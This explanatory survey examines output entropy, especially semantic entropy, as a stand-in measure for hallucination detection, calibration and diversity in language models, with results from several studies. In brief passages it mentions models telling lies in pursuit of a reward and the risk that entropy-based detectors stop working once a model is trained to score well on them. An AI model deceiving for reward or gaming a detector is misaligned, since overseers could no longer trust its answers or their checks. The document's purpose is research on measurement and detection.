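# Output entropy as a stand-in measure in AI alignment research

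## What output entropy measures and what a stand-in must do

Output entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is zero if the model would give the same answer every time, and high if the model spreads its probability over thousands of continuations. Researchers can compute it from the model alone, without an answer key or human judges, so they use it as a stand-in for properties that are much harder to measure: whether an answer is true, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how varied or original its writing is, how broadly it explores during training, and whether it is deceiving someone. How well this works depends on which entropy they compute and what they use it for.

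### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents this process as a tree. Each node is a partial text, each branch carries the probability of one next token, and a complete response is a path through the tree. The probability of a response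 is the product of the probabilities along its path.

A higher temperature flattens the next-token distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but the order of the tokens never changes. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they become roughly 91%, 7% and 2% at 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at 2. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give a short proof that the entropy of this distribution never falls as the temperature rises.

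Raising the sampling temperature raises the entropy of the next token without changing what the model has learned. Herbold and Lemmerich even say that choosing a temperature amounts to choosing a different language model. Two entropy figures are comparable only if they come from the same sampling settings, including any rule that discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

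The surprisal of a token or a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, $-\ln p$. A certain outcome has a surprisal of 0, an even chance 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred chance 4.61. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

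If $K$ outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln K$, the highest value possible for $K$ outcomes. An entropy of $H$ nats is easier to interpret when converted to $e^H$, the number of equally likely outcomes that would give the same entropy. For example, 0.90 nats corresponds to about two and a half equally likely outcomes.

Cross-entropy compares two distributions. Suppose that outcomes really follow $p$ while the model assigns them $q$. The model's average surprisal is then

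$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra surprisal from having the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, minimises the cross-entropy between the training text and the model's predictions.

Cross-entropy reflects a model's errors because it compares the model's distribution $q$ with the true distribution $p$, but output entropy can't, because it is calculated from $q$ alone. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 98% and Canberra 2%. Its output entropy is about 0.10 nats, close to the minimum. The true distribution puts all the probability on Canberra, so $H(p)$ is zero and the cross-entropy is the surprisal of Canberra, 3.91 nats, all of it KL divergence.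 Anyone who uses output entropy to judge truth, creativity or honesty is therefore inferring it from the model's own probabilities.

### Tokens, texts and meanings

"The entropy of the output" can refer to at least three quantities, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over the positions in a response. It takes little compute because it needs only one response and no comparison between answers. Its weakness is that it weights every position equally. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that a model may spread its probability over several acceptable phrasings while putting nearly all of it on one fact. "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but splitting probability between their first words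 raises token entropy as much as the same split between "Paris" and "Madrid" would.

Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. The two are closely related: as Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, set out, the entropy of a response of length $L$ is the sum of the next-token entropies that one would meet on average at each position,

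$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[H(Y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. Longer responses therefore tend to have more of it. Many researchers divide by length to compensate, a correction that, according to Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

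Because of the expectation in that formula, raising the temperature can lower the entropy of the whole text even though it raises the entropy of every next-token distribution. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a two-token toy model. In an invented example, a model starts a story with probability 90% and a refusal with probability 10%. The story can continue in 100 equally likely ways, while the refusal has one fixed wording. The sequence entropy is 4.47 nats at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the refusal's probability to 25% and lowers the entropy to 4.02 nats, because more of the probability goes to the branch where nothing varies. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real models often behave this way.

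Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers estimate sequence entropy from samples. For commercial models, they may also lack the full probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), a paper on how models handle questions about chance, reports that interfaces such as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's return log-probabilities only along the sequence the model produced, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low. The term "entropy" can also refer to a property of the finished text. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) separates the entropy of the model's distribution before sampling from the entropy of the token frequencies in the finished text. The two can differ because a text can use a wide range of words even if the model was nearly certain of each one.

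Semantic entropy is entropy over meanings. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, add up the probability in each group and take the entropy of the result. Without access to probabilities, they use the share of samples in each group.

Suppose that a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Counted as strings, they are ten different outcomes with a share of one tenth each, which gives $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Counted as meanings, they give

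$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.90 | 6 |
| All Canberra | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |
| All Sydney | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

The string column doesn't distinguish the three cases, because any ten distinct strings give an entropy of 2.30. The meaning column separates the mixed case from the other two, but it doesn't separate a model that is always right from one that is always wrong. Hoche and colleagues consider this correct for such a measure, because ten copies of one false answer belong in one group, and the low entropy reflects the model's confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced.

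These figures are also estimates from a small sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequency version of semantic entropy at various sample sizes with a reference value from 100 samples. With ten samples, the usual number, the estimate was too low on average because a small sample misses rarer meanings.

Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The grouping procedure put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy marked the answer as unreliable, while the entropy over strings did not. In another example, the model gave the same correct answer about the construction industry in three different wordings. There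 the entropy over strings marked the answer as unreliable, and semantic entropy correctly did not. Current work treats the measures as alternatives. For example, *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in AI agents, lists token entropy, length-normalised entropy over sampled answers and semantic entropy as three separate baselines.

### The same number, read in opposite ways

Farquhar and colleagues treat high semantic entropy as a warning. If a model's answers to a factual question have several different meanings, the system should decline to answer or tell the user to be careful. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also uses semantic entropy, but to measure the breadth of a model's ideas, so a high value is good. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good attempts, researchers worry when the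 entropy gets too low. Herbold and Lemmerich note that random sampling makes desirable diversity possible but is also directly related to hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods.

Whether a given entropy is good or bad depends on the task, which the formula doesn't take into account. An entropy of 0.90 nats is too high for answers about the capital of Australia, because the question has one answer and four samples in ten missed it. The same entropy would be too low for ten birthday present suggestions, because six of them would be the same present.

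### Four tests of a stand-in

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for strokes and deaths takes years, so many trials measure blood pressure instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as something that a trial measures in place of the patient's actual well-being, functioning or survival. Other evidence has to support the expectation that the surrogate predicts the benefit to patients. Psychologists cannot directly observe a trait such as personality, so they speak of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

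Four tests for a good stand-in follow from these traditions and the mathematics above. It should change when its target changes (tracking), and few other things should change it (specificity). Researchers should compute it at the right level, whether token, text or meaning (level). Its link to the target should still hold when someone changes entropy on purpose (intervention).

Researchers report tracking most often. For detectors, they usually report it as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (say, a wrong answer) above a random negative one (a right answer). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If entropy has an AUROC of 0.8, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in four out of five such pairs. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC and still give no usable estimate of how likely an error is.

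It also matters what a stand-in is compared with. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* found that the correlation between semantic entropy and older diversity measures varied across datasets, and suggested this was because the older measures mostly capture wording. That may well be right, but a poor measure of ideas would also correlate unevenly with measures of wording. Only a comparison with the ideas themselves, for instance as people count them, could show whether semantic entropy measures ideas well.

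A measure can track its target but lack specificity because it also tracks other things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike, and whether benchmarks for different concepts ranked them less alike. One widely used accuracy score for social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Output entropy may have the same problem, because temperature, response length, freedom of phrasing and the number of acceptable answers can all change it. Researchers who find higher entropy in wrong answers have to show that longer answers or vaguer questions don't explain the difference.

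Whether to measure entropy over strings or over meanings depends on the purpose. Bahri and Wieting study watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of tokens that let the model's owner recognise its text later. A watermark requires freedom in the choice of tokens but works just as well if every version means the same thing, so they need entropy over strings. They expect it to be higher for a request for a dreamy haiku than for a question about where Mount Whitney is.

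A researcher also cannot convert one level into another at a fixed rate. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found in its regressions that higher entropy per token went with more diverse meanings, but that fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) nearly tripled the strength of that relation. Token entropy alone would therefore be a bad way to compare a model's diversity before and after fine-tuning.

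A correlation in observational data is also weak evidence of what will happen when someone changes one of the variables. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* cites international guidance under which drug regulators look for trial evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the clinical outcome, because an association alone is not enough. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation in 1975, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something.

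The collapse has several possible mechanisms. The most important one here is causal Goodhart, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality. But a developer who selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

Temperature is the simplest example of how output entropy can fail the intervention test. At a fixed temperature, high entropy may well go with gaps in what a model has learned, but doubling the temperature raises next-token entropy without creating new gaps. A detector that only reads entropy from a model nobody is adjusting doesn't need entropy to pass the test, at least until someone trains the model to score well on the detector. Developers who raise policy entropy (a model's average token entropy on its own responses) during reinforcement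 learning, hoping to improve exploration, depend entirely on entropy passing it.

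## Semantic entropy as a detector of arbitrary errors

Semantic entropy can detect arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. These are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a language model that is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical. They distinguish confabulations from mistakes that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, from lies told in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

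If nothing the model has learned determines the answer, its sampled answers will often differ in meaning, so the entropy over meanings will be high. Low entropy rules out only such arbitrary errors, since a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### From ten answers to one number

The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues has five steps.

1. Sample about ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1, discarding very unlikely tokens. Also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's best attempt. This is the answer that the researchers mark as right or wrong.
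2. Compare the sampled answers in pairs, asking whether each one entails the other. The comparison takes the question into account. "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Put answers that entail each other in one group. Each new answer needs comparing only with the first member of every existing group, and it starts a new group if it matches none.
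4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total so that the groups sum to 1.
5. Take the entropy of the result.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer follows from many specific ones. "She was born in Europe" follows from "She was born in Spain" and also from "She was born in Italy", so a one-way test could put two contradictory answers in the same group. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check entailment because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. They also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller model already trained for this kind of comparison.

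The probabilities in step 4 are length-normalised. If answer $s$ has $N$ tokens, its weight is the geometric mean of their probabilities, and group $C_i$ receives

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} \tilde p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \tilde p(s \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

The division is necessary because length-normalised weights can add up to more than 1. The discrete variant uses each group's share of the samples instead and detects errors about as well. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions give nearly identical distributions on average.

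Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had introduced semantic entropy in a 2023 paper, *Semantic Uncertainty*. That version averaged the log-probabilities over the samples, while the 2024 version weights each one by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues report in a blog post that this change gave much better results, although both estimators should have the same expected value. They also fixed software bugs that had made the 2023 results look much worse than they should have. They estimate that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and they recommend using about five samples.

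### Splitting a long text into questions

Two versions of a biography may agree on some claims and differ on others, so asking whether they mean the same thing isn't useful. Resampling each sentence doesn't help either, because one sample may describe the person's family and the next their profession. The entropy then reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than about the facts themselves.

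Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a language model to list the factual claims in the text and, for each claim, write six questions it could have answered. The original model then gives three new, short answers to each question. They compute the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and average it over the six questions. Averaging matters because one question gives a very coarse score, since four answers can be grouped in only five ways (all alike, three and one, two pairs, one pair and two singles, or all different).

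GPT-4 often declined to answer, so the researchers set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". They also loosened the entailment test for these short answers, counting two as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy was better at ranking false claims above true ones than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small and covered only one model, and Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the procedure's errors came from badly aimed questions.

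### The 2024 results

In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct) on 400 short test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple mathematics. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues left out the background passages that some datasets supply, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had these passages.

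Three other methods served as baselines for semantic entropy. Naive entropy is the length-normalised entropy over strings. P(True) involves showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the most probable one is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true". The prompt also included up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. The third baseline was a logistic regression trained to predict from the model's final internal state whether the answer will be right.

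Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the classifier. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

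These AUROCs measure the detection of wrong answers of every kind, and nobody labelled which errors were arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, since missing other kinds of error, which it was not designed to find, also lowers its score. They also infer that arbitrary errors are a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy outperformed a logistic regression classifier that can in principle detect other kinds too. That inference is plausible but indirect. The classifier is simple and was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, which could by itself explain its lower score.

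### Later comparisons

The models in the 2024 study are several generations old, and more recent comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. Hoche and colleagues tested six newer open models on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which used questions about images. Standard semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.610, below the 0.640 of plain token entropy. On WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, it scored 0.488, which is no better than guessing.

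They traced most of the problem to the model that decides whether two answers mean the same. When they replaced it with one they had trained for the purpose, semantic entropy's score rose to 0.726, and on the trivia dataset TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The low baseline figure shows how much the method depends on this model, which many users take off the shelf. It is not a failed replication of the 2024 result, because Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 for this step on sentence-length answers, while Hoche and colleagues' baseline used a smaller entailment model.

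*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on twelve open models that answer questions about images. The best method depended on the length of the answer. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the 2024 study, also co-authored this one.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Token or string entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length answers | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
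| Hoche and colleagues, standard comparison model | 0.610 | 0.640 | not tested |
| Hoche and colleagues, purpose-trained comparison model | 0.726 | 0.678 | not tested |
| Seifi and colleagues, short answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Seifi and colleagues, sentence-length answers | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Seifi and colleagues, long answers | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

In Seifi and colleagues' rows, token entropy is the entropy of the most uncertain token in the response. In Hoche and colleagues' second row, the trained model also gives more weight to the entropy of the tokens that carry the answer.

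The rows can be compared within a study but not between studies. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that researchers in this field compare their results even though they define a correct answer differently and often leave the definition implicit. For example, an answer may have to match the reference exactly or only have the same meaning.

On multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into only one or two groups on average, so semantic entropy had little variation to measure. On long answers, it beat token entropy by a wide margin because the uncertainty of any one token is only weakly related to whether a long answer is right. A variant called kernel language entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy at every answer length. It uses the same samples but replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity.

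P(True) improved with model size in tests by Seifi and colleagues, who used a simpler version that shows the model only its own answer. Its average score across all benchmarks rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion, while kernel language entropy stayed at 0.73 to 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) scored 0.76 and kernel language entropy 0.72, and P(True) used about a fifth of the compute. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed the same trend in 2024 and suggested that P(True) might become competitive for very capable models. If the trend continues beyond 72 billion parameters, asking a large model whether its answer is true would be more accurate than sampling ten more answers and would use less compute.

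None of these methods makes a model safe to rely on. Seifi and colleagues measured what share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. With the best single method, it could answer 51% of the questions with short answers, 65% of those with sentence-length answers and 36% of those with long answers. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 78%, 86% and 70%.

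### Why token entropy can be near zero while answers scatter

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested seven pairings of a small model with a larger one on five benchmarks. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations, whether the small model's answers were right or wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The correct answer was B. The samples form four groups, so the semantic entropy is

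$$-(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2) = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

or 1.33 nats.

The two numbers can't both describe the same distribution. The meaning of an answer depends only on its text, so entropy over meanings can't exceed sequence entropy, which is the sum of the expected token entropies. A model that gave D a probability of 1 would have answered D all five times, so the zero must come from how the entropy was measured. Mudgal computed the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged it over the response, but he does not explain why this gives zero when the sampled answers vary.

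Averaging entropy over tokens can produce a very low figure. If a 40-token response contains one token that decides the answer, with an entropy of 1.92 bits, and the other 39 tokens are certain, the mean is about 0.05 bits.

Temperature has a larger effect. Suppose the four options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first rises to 0.997 and the others fall to 0.001 each, which reduces the entropy from 1.92 bits to 0.03. Averaged over a five-token answer, that is less than 0.01 bits. Mudgal reports a temperature of 0.7 for all his experiments, so a low temperature would explain his zero only if the single answer and the five samples were generated at different temperatures.

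Seifi and colleagues measured the effect of temperature. On short answers, the entropy of the most uncertain token had an AUROC of 0.62 at the temperature that produced the answer, 0.1, and 0.75 in a second pass at a temperature of 1. Mudgal concludes that token entropy doesn't detect errors in small models, but he more likely measured it in a way that hid the uncertainty. For the four smallest models in Seifi and colleagues' test, with 2 billion parameters each, the second pass gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.68 across all benchmarks, which is weak but better than guessing.

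### Meanings that a small sample misses

Semantic entropy has measurement problems of its own. To correct the underestimate that comes from small samples, McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that they haven't seen. Let $n$ be the number of samples, $k$ the number of meanings among them, and $f_1$ the number of meanings that occur exactly once. The estimated total number of meanings, which McCabe and colleagues call the semantic alphabet size, is

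$$\hat S = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

The fraction of meanings that the sample has covered is then $\hat C = k/\hat S$. The corrected entropy scales down every observed share $\hat p_i$ by this fraction, to leave room for the unseen meanings:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the probability that a meaning with that share appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight to compensate for others that the sample missed.

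In the Australian capital example, six answers meant Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. One of the three meanings occurs only once, so $\hat C = 0.9$ and $\hat S = 30/9 = 3.33$. The corrected entropy is 1.06 nats instead of 0.90. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the formula for $\hat S$ fails because its denominator is zero. McCabe and colleagues then use a second estimate, which they compute from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. Otherwise, they take the larger of the two estimates.

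The correction reduced the mean squared error, measured against a 100-sample reference value, for every combination of five models and four datasets. The improvement was greatest on biomedical questions, some of which have up to 15 reference answers. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

A biased estimate of semantic entropy can still rank questions well, and AUROC measures only ranking. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, compared sample sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy predicted a billion-parameter model's errors with an AUROC of 0.791 using three samples, 0.865 using five and 0.862 using ten. Five samples are enough to flag likely errors on questions like these. Correcting the bias matters more when the entropy value itself is used, for instance to compare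 two models or to apply a fixed threshold to different datasets.

McCabe and colleagues also found that the estimated number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers better than standard semantic entropy did. The number of different things a model might say is much easier to explain to a user than an entropy in nats.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explains that grouping answers with distinct meanings together makes the entropy too low, and putting paraphrases in separate groups makes it too high.

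The BSkyB question is a case of splitting. Farquhar and colleagues print three answers to it, one with only the year and two with the full date, and this split gives an entropy of 0.64 nats instead of zero. The opposite happened with a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the difference matters in that context.

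Longer answers are more likely to end up in separate groups, even when they agree on the main point. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, nearly all of its answers named Canberra, but several added invented details, such as a wrong region or a made-up history. A short answer does not entail those details, so the answers went into separate groups and the entropy came out close to its maximum. They solved this by extracting the short final answer before comparing. This is the right choice for someone who only wants the name of the city, but it hides the invented details, which were themselves arbitrary errors.

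Hoche and colleagues tested how well standard tools compare answers, using 1,000 pairs for each test. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence saying the same. A general-purpose sentence encoder made the opposite error, giving a similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, because the rest of the wording was the same.

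Their own comparison model was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B that another model had marked as right or wrong. The training pulled right answers to the same question together and pushed wrong ones away from them. Unlike the original, this version of semantic entropy therefore depends on labelled answers, although the labels came from a dataset outside the tests. Showing the comparison model the question as well as the answers raised the AUROC of one method from 0.742 to 0.759. Pishehvar and colleagues found the opposite with an ordinary entailment model. When they put each answer in a question-and-answer template, the model failed to match even nearly identical answers, probably because it had not been trained on such templates.

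More samples don't fully make up for an unreliable judge. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Yu and Liu (2026) model a judge that calls two answers equivalent with probability $q$ if their meanings differ and $q + \Delta w_c$ if both have meaning $c$. The weight $w_c$ lets the judge recognise some meanings more easily than others, for example because the answers that express them are shorter. They asked how small the judge's advantage $\Delta$ can become, as the number of samples $n$ grows, before it is impossible to estimate the entropy accurately.

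With three meanings, $\Delta$ must shrink more slowly than $n^{-3/4}$ if the weights are equal, and more slowly than $n^{-5/8}$, a stricter requirement, for almost any set of unequal weights. The stricter requirement holds even if the researcher knows the weights exactly and the judge recognises every meaning at least as well as before. Knowing the weights doesn't let the researcher correct any single verdict, because the researcher doesn't know which meaning the answers have. These results concern very large samples and judges barely better than chance, so they give no error bar for ten answers. But they do show that a judge's average accuracy is not enough to predict how useful it will be for estimating entropy.

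### Separating uncertainty from difficulty

Even a high AUROC can be misleading if semantic entropy only measures how hard a question looks. Pishehvar and colleagues found this in their own results on routing, where a system sends each question to a small, cheap model and passes it to a larger one if the small model's answer seems unreliable. On a set of 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another.

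They then tried a score that needed no model: the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple text search can extract from the question. It had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples and dozens of entailment comparisons used to compute semantic entropy had added nothing to what was visible in the question.

On GSM8K, semantic entropy passed the same test, with an AUROC of 0.871 on 250 problems compared with 0.649 for difficulty, which the researchers measured as the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. A working system wouldn't have that solution, so the comparison favoured difficulty. A second sample of 150 problems gave 0.863 and 0.621. On this benchmark, semantic entropy therefore carried information about the particular question beyond its difficulty. Its raw scores on the two benchmarks were almost the same, so the difference between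 them showed up only in the comparison with difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so their 0.790 may partly reflect difficulty.

The two arithmetic runs used the same questions and models, but their AUROCs differed by 0.037 because the random samples differed. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore disregard differences below about 0.04 in their setting. Averages over many models vary less. In Seifi and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, the AUROCs had a standard deviation of at most 0.01 between random seeds.

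Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors on GSM8K well, but it was worse at predicting whether the larger model would fix them, with an AUROC of 0.734. The small model's answers vary both on problems that only it fails and on problems that both models fail, and only the first kind is worth passing to the larger model. Mudgal reports that routing by semantic entropy raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but he used only 20 to 50 questions per test and did not compare it with passing on the same number of questions at random. Pishehvar and colleagues did, and found an advantage of at most 9 points over random routing.

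The compute used for sampling can cancel such a gain. The larger model in the GSM8K test had about 12 times as many parameters as the small one, so Pishehvar and colleagues counted each of its answers as 12 units of compute and each answer from the small model as 1. With ten samples per question and 56% of questions passed to the larger model, routing used 16.7 units per question, more than the 12 units for using the larger model every time. With five samples, it used 11.6 units and answered 52% of the problems correctly, compared with 48% for the larger model alone.

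## Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whether a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital or always names Sydney. Reading low entropy as a sign of truth relies on two inferences. The first is that if the sampled answers agree in meaning, the model puts most of its probability on one answer and would give it again. The second is that this answer is probably right, which is false in the Sydney case.

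The second step is sound, apart from sampling error. The third needs the further premise that a model settles on one answer only if it learned the right one in training, but a misconception that appears often in the training text can concentrate probability on one answer just as a fact can. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives the usual argument for the premise, which is that a model that confidently knows an answer should concentrate its probability there. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a model knows the answer whenever its probability is concentrated. Agreement among samples shows that an answer is stable, and how often stable answers are right depends on the model and the questions.

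In *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the study, Sebastian Farquhar said that the method he and his colleagues had developed would not catch consistent mistakes. He added that the most dangerous failures come from systems that do something bad while being "confident and systematic".

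### How common repeated errors are

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning, but those answers can still be wrong. In *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), about 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers with zero semantic entropy were wrong on a Chinese set of factual questions, and 25% on TriviaQA. For the larger ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%. These shares follow from the precision scores in the paper.

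The share of errors that repeat depends heavily on how a repeated error is defined. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) drew only three answers per question and called an error repeated if at least two of them matched. For example, one model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. By this definition, 59% to 77% of the errors that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made on three datasets were repeated.

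The two results are compatible. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise something different each time. At least two of three samples will match about 90% of the time, but all of ten samples will match only 11% of the time.

Darshan and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Repeated errors made up 65% to 77% of LLaDA's errors but only 16% to 30% of Dream's. Both models failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Whether an error repeats therefore depends partly on the model, not just on the question.

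### Detection tests on repeated errors

Agreement among samples is bound to detect repeated errors poorly. Darshan and colleagues measured how well disagreement among the three answers separated errors from correct answers. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for changing errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. As they point out, this is circular, because they had used the same agreement to define the two types. They then tried two other measures, based on the wording and the embeddings of the full responses. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. This isn't independent evidence either, since both measures compare the same three responses.

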